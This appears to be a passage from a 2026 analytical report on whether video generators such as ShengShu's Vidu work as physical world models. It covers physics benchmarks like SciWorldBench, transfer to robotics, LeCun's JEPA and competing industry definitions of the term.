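Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found faults in Physics-IQ itself. Prompts were unclear for 69 of the 198 test videos, and 59 videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a paintbrush lying on a rotating platform, but the paintbrush actually rotated on top of it. The researchers corrected these faults and changed the scoring so that every experiment counts equally. For each measure of overlap between real and generated movement, the new score is the model's overlap divided by the overlap between the two real takes. If the two takes overlap by 0.8 and the generated video by 0.4, the model scores 0.5.

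The best of six models scored about 35 on the repaired test in June. By October, the top scores were 43.56 for models given a single picture and 45.12 for models given video, according to *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026). This is clear progress in four months, but the 2025 figures aren't comparable with these scores because repairing the test by itself changed the models' ranking.

A comparison with one recording can't show which law a model broke. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, therefore measured physical relationships directly in 40 tasks. For a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v under gravity g, the greatest height H and the distance R are

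H = v² / 4g and R = v² / g, so H / R = 1/4

Speed and gravity cancel out, and a program can check the ratio in pixels without knowing the scale of the scene. The best of the eight models tested, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100 over all tasks. Vidu was not among the eight. Simple animations that obeyed the laws averaged 97.5 on the physical measurements, so measurement errors explain little of the gap.

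The results depended heavily on the task. All eight models scored at least 93 for water settling at the same level in connected vessels, which mostly requires the final picture to look right. The average for free fall was only 26.61. Every clip passed the check for visual consistency, which contributes up to 15 points, so between 14 and 17 points out of 100 came from the physics. The models showed balls falling, but the distance did not grow with the square of the time, as it should have. No model earned any physics points for showing ice with a stone inside melting in water.

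### Vidu and the peeled orange

If an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have learned how things fall, or it may only be following a prompt that mentions falling (*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, 2026). To separate these explanations, *SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses 222 pairs of experiments and leaves the results out of the prompts. The experiments in each pair differ in one condition and have opposite results. For example, an orange in its peel floats because the peel holds air, while a peeled orange sinks. A model passes only if it gets both videos right, and Seedance 2.5 failed this pair because it made both oranges float.

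This is the most useful test for assessing ShengShu because it includes Vidu Q3 Pro. The table shows six of the ten models. The last column covers only pairs in which both videos showed a clear result. The bottom row is calculated for a hypothetical model that sets up every experiment properly and is equally likely to show either result.

| Model | Correct videos, % | Both videos correct, % | Same result twice, % |
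|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 53.8 | 24.8 | 55.7 |
| Kling 3.0 | 45.0 | 15.8 | 66.9 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | 44.6 | 15.3 | 72.2 |
| Wan 3.0 | 43.2 | 12.6 | 74.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super (Nvidia) | 37.8 | 9.0 | 79.3 |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion parameters | 16.2 | 1.4 | 91.7 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 25 | 50 |

Vidu came third, so ShengShu's generator is competitive, but no model got both videos right more often than the coin would. Vidu still responds to the changed conditions in the right direction. It got 34 pairs completely right and, based on the published percentages, at most 16 the wrong way round, whereas a coin would produce equal numbers of each. In most pairs, however, it produces the familiar result despite the change.

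That is unsurprising given how these models learn. Suppose that 95 of every 100 training clips of oranges in water show a floating orange. A network that always predicts floating would be wrong about only five, so learning the effect of peel would reduce its average error very little. It would need to learn that effect to predict every clip correctly, but training stops long before predictions are perfect. Predicting video well therefore requires a model of physical behaviour only if "well" means much more accurately than today's generators manage.

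Yang and colleagues also gave the six open models a written description of what should happen. The average share of pairs with both videos correct rose from 5.6 to 19.5 per cent, so the models often failed to show the right result even with the description. An AI model judges the videos in this benchmark, and its verdicts don't always match people's. That could affect the order of models with similar scores, such as Kling and Vidu, but would hardly change the overall findings.

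### Does it carry over to robots, and does scale help?

Low physics scores don't refute the claim that learning from video carries over to action. Zhu's group built Motus on the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, the weakest model in the table, which got three of 222 pairs right. Motus still completed 87 per cent of its trials in randomised simulated scenes. A robot can place a block on a plate without being able to predict what happens to a peeled orange, as long as it can predict where its gripper will be in a second and that the block will move with it. Common movements like these are what models learn best from video.

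Results from November 2026 support that claim, at least for first-person video. Nvidia's GR00T 2 starts from a video model and predicts frames and movements together, as Motus does. It was trained on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people and 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots. According to *世界模型变天了* (2026), an article in TMTPost, the model succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on 50 tasks the robot had never practised, and in 95 per cent after five demonstrations of each. A larger share of human video raised task completion on real robots from 50 to 70 per cent. For G0.7, a model from the Chinese company Galaxea (星海图), adding first-person video raised the success rate for picking up and placing things without practice from 12 to 54 per cent.

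All of this is video of hands at work, which is much closer to a robot's job than the films and clips that Vidu is trained on. In the tests of Motus2, too, a generator trained on ordinary web video failed completely until it was also trained on recordings of hands. ShengShu introduced Motubrain 2.0 the same week in November. According to 科技日报, it can attempt an unfamiliar task without retraining after being shown a video of a person doing it, but the article gives no success rate.

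Scores on *SciWorldBench* rise slowly with model size. Nvidia's Cosmos3 got both videos right in 5.4 per cent of pairs with 16 billion parameters and in 9.0 per cent with 64 billion. In the Wan 2.2 family, the figure was 1.4 per cent for the small model and 3.6 per cent for a larger one. If quadrupling the size adds only three or four points each time, size alone is a very expensive way to reach a reliable model. Better-chosen data may be cheaper. Yang and colleagues suggest training on matched pairs of videos, so that the network can no longer succeed just by producing the usual result.

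### Three other routes

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, objects to predicting pixels at all. Most of what a camera records, such as the grain of the table or the glitter on the water, is useless for deciding what to do, and much of it is unpredictable. LeCun's method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead. With x for what the model sees and y for what is hidden or comes later, it reduces

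L = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

E is a network that turns pictures into a short list of features, and P predicts one list from the other. In the cup example, E can keep the cup's position and drop the wood grain. E could also learn to output the same numbers for every picture, which would make the error zero but the features worthless, so training needs safeguards against this.

Supporters of video models can reply that people can easily check a finished video, and that a diffusion model only has to produce plausible ripples, not predict each one correctly. There is also direct evidence that predicting frames helps robots, but Kapoor and colleagues kept most of that benefit without fully generating the frames, which supports LeCun's position. AMI Labs' evidence is still modest. In October 2026 its H-JEPA raised planning success from 18 to 73 per cent, according to 科技日报, but this was in a simulated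 maze, which is much simpler than a kitchen. The two methods can also work together. Rädsch and colleagues cite research that uses LeCun-style models to steer video generators towards more realistic physics.

In June 2026, the team of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and co-founder of World Labs, divided world models by their output into renderers (pixels), simulators (shapes and physical states) and planners (actions). Vidu is a renderer in this scheme. The objection to relying on a renderer is that a cup in its picture has no measurable position or size, so a program can't easily look behind the cup or calculate whether a gripper will hit it. The cup may also change while it is out of sight.

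Explicit scenes have drawbacks, however. Someone has to obtain the shapes, and cloth, smoke and water are hard to describe as solid objects. Video generators also learn a good deal of geometry without being given any, and the leading models in WorldArena scored above 90 for 3D accuracy. Fysiverse, released in July 2026 by a team under Zhang Lihua of Fudan University, is a compromise. It uses a physics engine to calculate what will happen, then a generative model to show what it looks like.

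Google's Genie models, the latest of which came out on 27 October 2026, also generate pixels, but the scene responds as the user moves through it. The argument for this design over fixed clips is that a model that never receives an action can't learn to predict what would happen if someone pushed an object the other way. ShengShu has largely accepted this point, since its five-level scale puts interaction above plain generation and Vidu S1 responds to spoken directions. The remaining argument for starting with ordinary video is that it is the cheapest data to use and a developer can add actions later. Steering a view with a few commands is also still far from controlling the force of a robot's fingers.

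### Language models move into robotics

CNBC's coverage of the April deal, *Alibaba leads $290m investment for Shengshu Vidu AI world model*, gave a different reason for the investment, presenting the move to world models as a response to the limits of language models. CNBC cited *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly, who argues that chatbots have supplied the knowledge part of intelligence and that robots also need to understand the physical world. Zhu similarly argues that a language model has no real sense of heavy and light or hard and soft.

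By the end of the year that contrast looked much too sharp. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model not built for robots. It succeeded in 64.9 per cent of trials on RoboDojo, a simulator for two-armed robots, according to TMTPost. Its predecessor had scored 27.6 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 29.8 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 34.2. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 outscores most AI systems designed specifically for robot control. On 13 November OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its core research group.

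*SciWorldBench* contains an even more awkward result for supporters of video models. Cosmos3-Super can both answer in text and generate video. When asked to say in text what would happen, it got both halves of a pair right 63.1 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent in video. Writing "it sinks" is easier than generating eight seconds of sinking, and a robot needs more than text to grip a cup. But world models were supposed to add knowledge of cause and effect, and this model showed far more of it in text than in video.

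These models also learn from pictures, so they are no longer pure language models. A simulator doesn't test everything a real robot must do, such as react within a few hundredths of a second when something slips. TMTPost describes a division of labour in which a general model plans and a specialised one controls the movements. Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which works this way, sorted car parts with 96 per cent success at Mercedes-Benz factories, though Google did not publish how long the trial lasted or how many attempts it included.

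Zhu's current position is compatible with this. He told 科技日报 in December that neither language models nor world models would reach general intelligence alone and that the two would have to merge. That is more cautious than ShengShu's April statement that a general world model captures the physical world "more naturally" than language models do.

### November 2026: what is a good world model?

Researchers can't settle whether video generators are good world models until they agree on what the term means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* found no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) offers a way to reduce the disagreement: predicting the world and choosing actions can both be treated as filling in missing information from what is known, so one model can do both. Motus does this with its separate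 noise levels.

In November companies began to compete over the standard itself. Baidu presented Apollo World, a simulator for its driverless taxis, on 3 November together with five criteria. Two are minimum requirements:

- **Causality:** the model works forwards in time and predicts the next moment from the present one.
- **Interactivity:** when the car does something different, the rest of the scene has to change too.

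The other three measure quality: physical accuracy, stability over long runs, and a speed that doesn't drop as scenes get more complex.

By this standard Vidu Q3 is not a world model, because it generates the whole clip at once and nobody can intervene. Vidu S1 would probably meet both minimum requirements. ShengShu's own scale, however, counts plain video generation as the first level. Each company's definition suits its products. Baidu, for example, needs a simulator in which pedestrians react to a braking car. So far, the only evidence that Apollo World meets the five criteria comes from Baidu itself.

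Baidu's idea of causality is also weaker than it sounds, because a model can generate every frame in the right order and still make the peeled orange float. *SciWorldBench* tests whether a changed condition leads to the right change in the result. That falls partly under interactivity and partly under physical accuracy, and a model could pass on interactivity even if it changed the scene in the wrong way.

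On 24 November, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (智源研究院) published an independent set of tests with 158 measures. Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 came first among 16 world models with 53.32 points. The closed models averaged 48.7 points and the open ones 30.3. The academy found weaknesses in spatial reasoning, physical laws, and cause and effect. TMTPost notes that the industry still has no agreed pass mark for physical accuracy, so it isn't clear whether 53 points is enough for any particular job.
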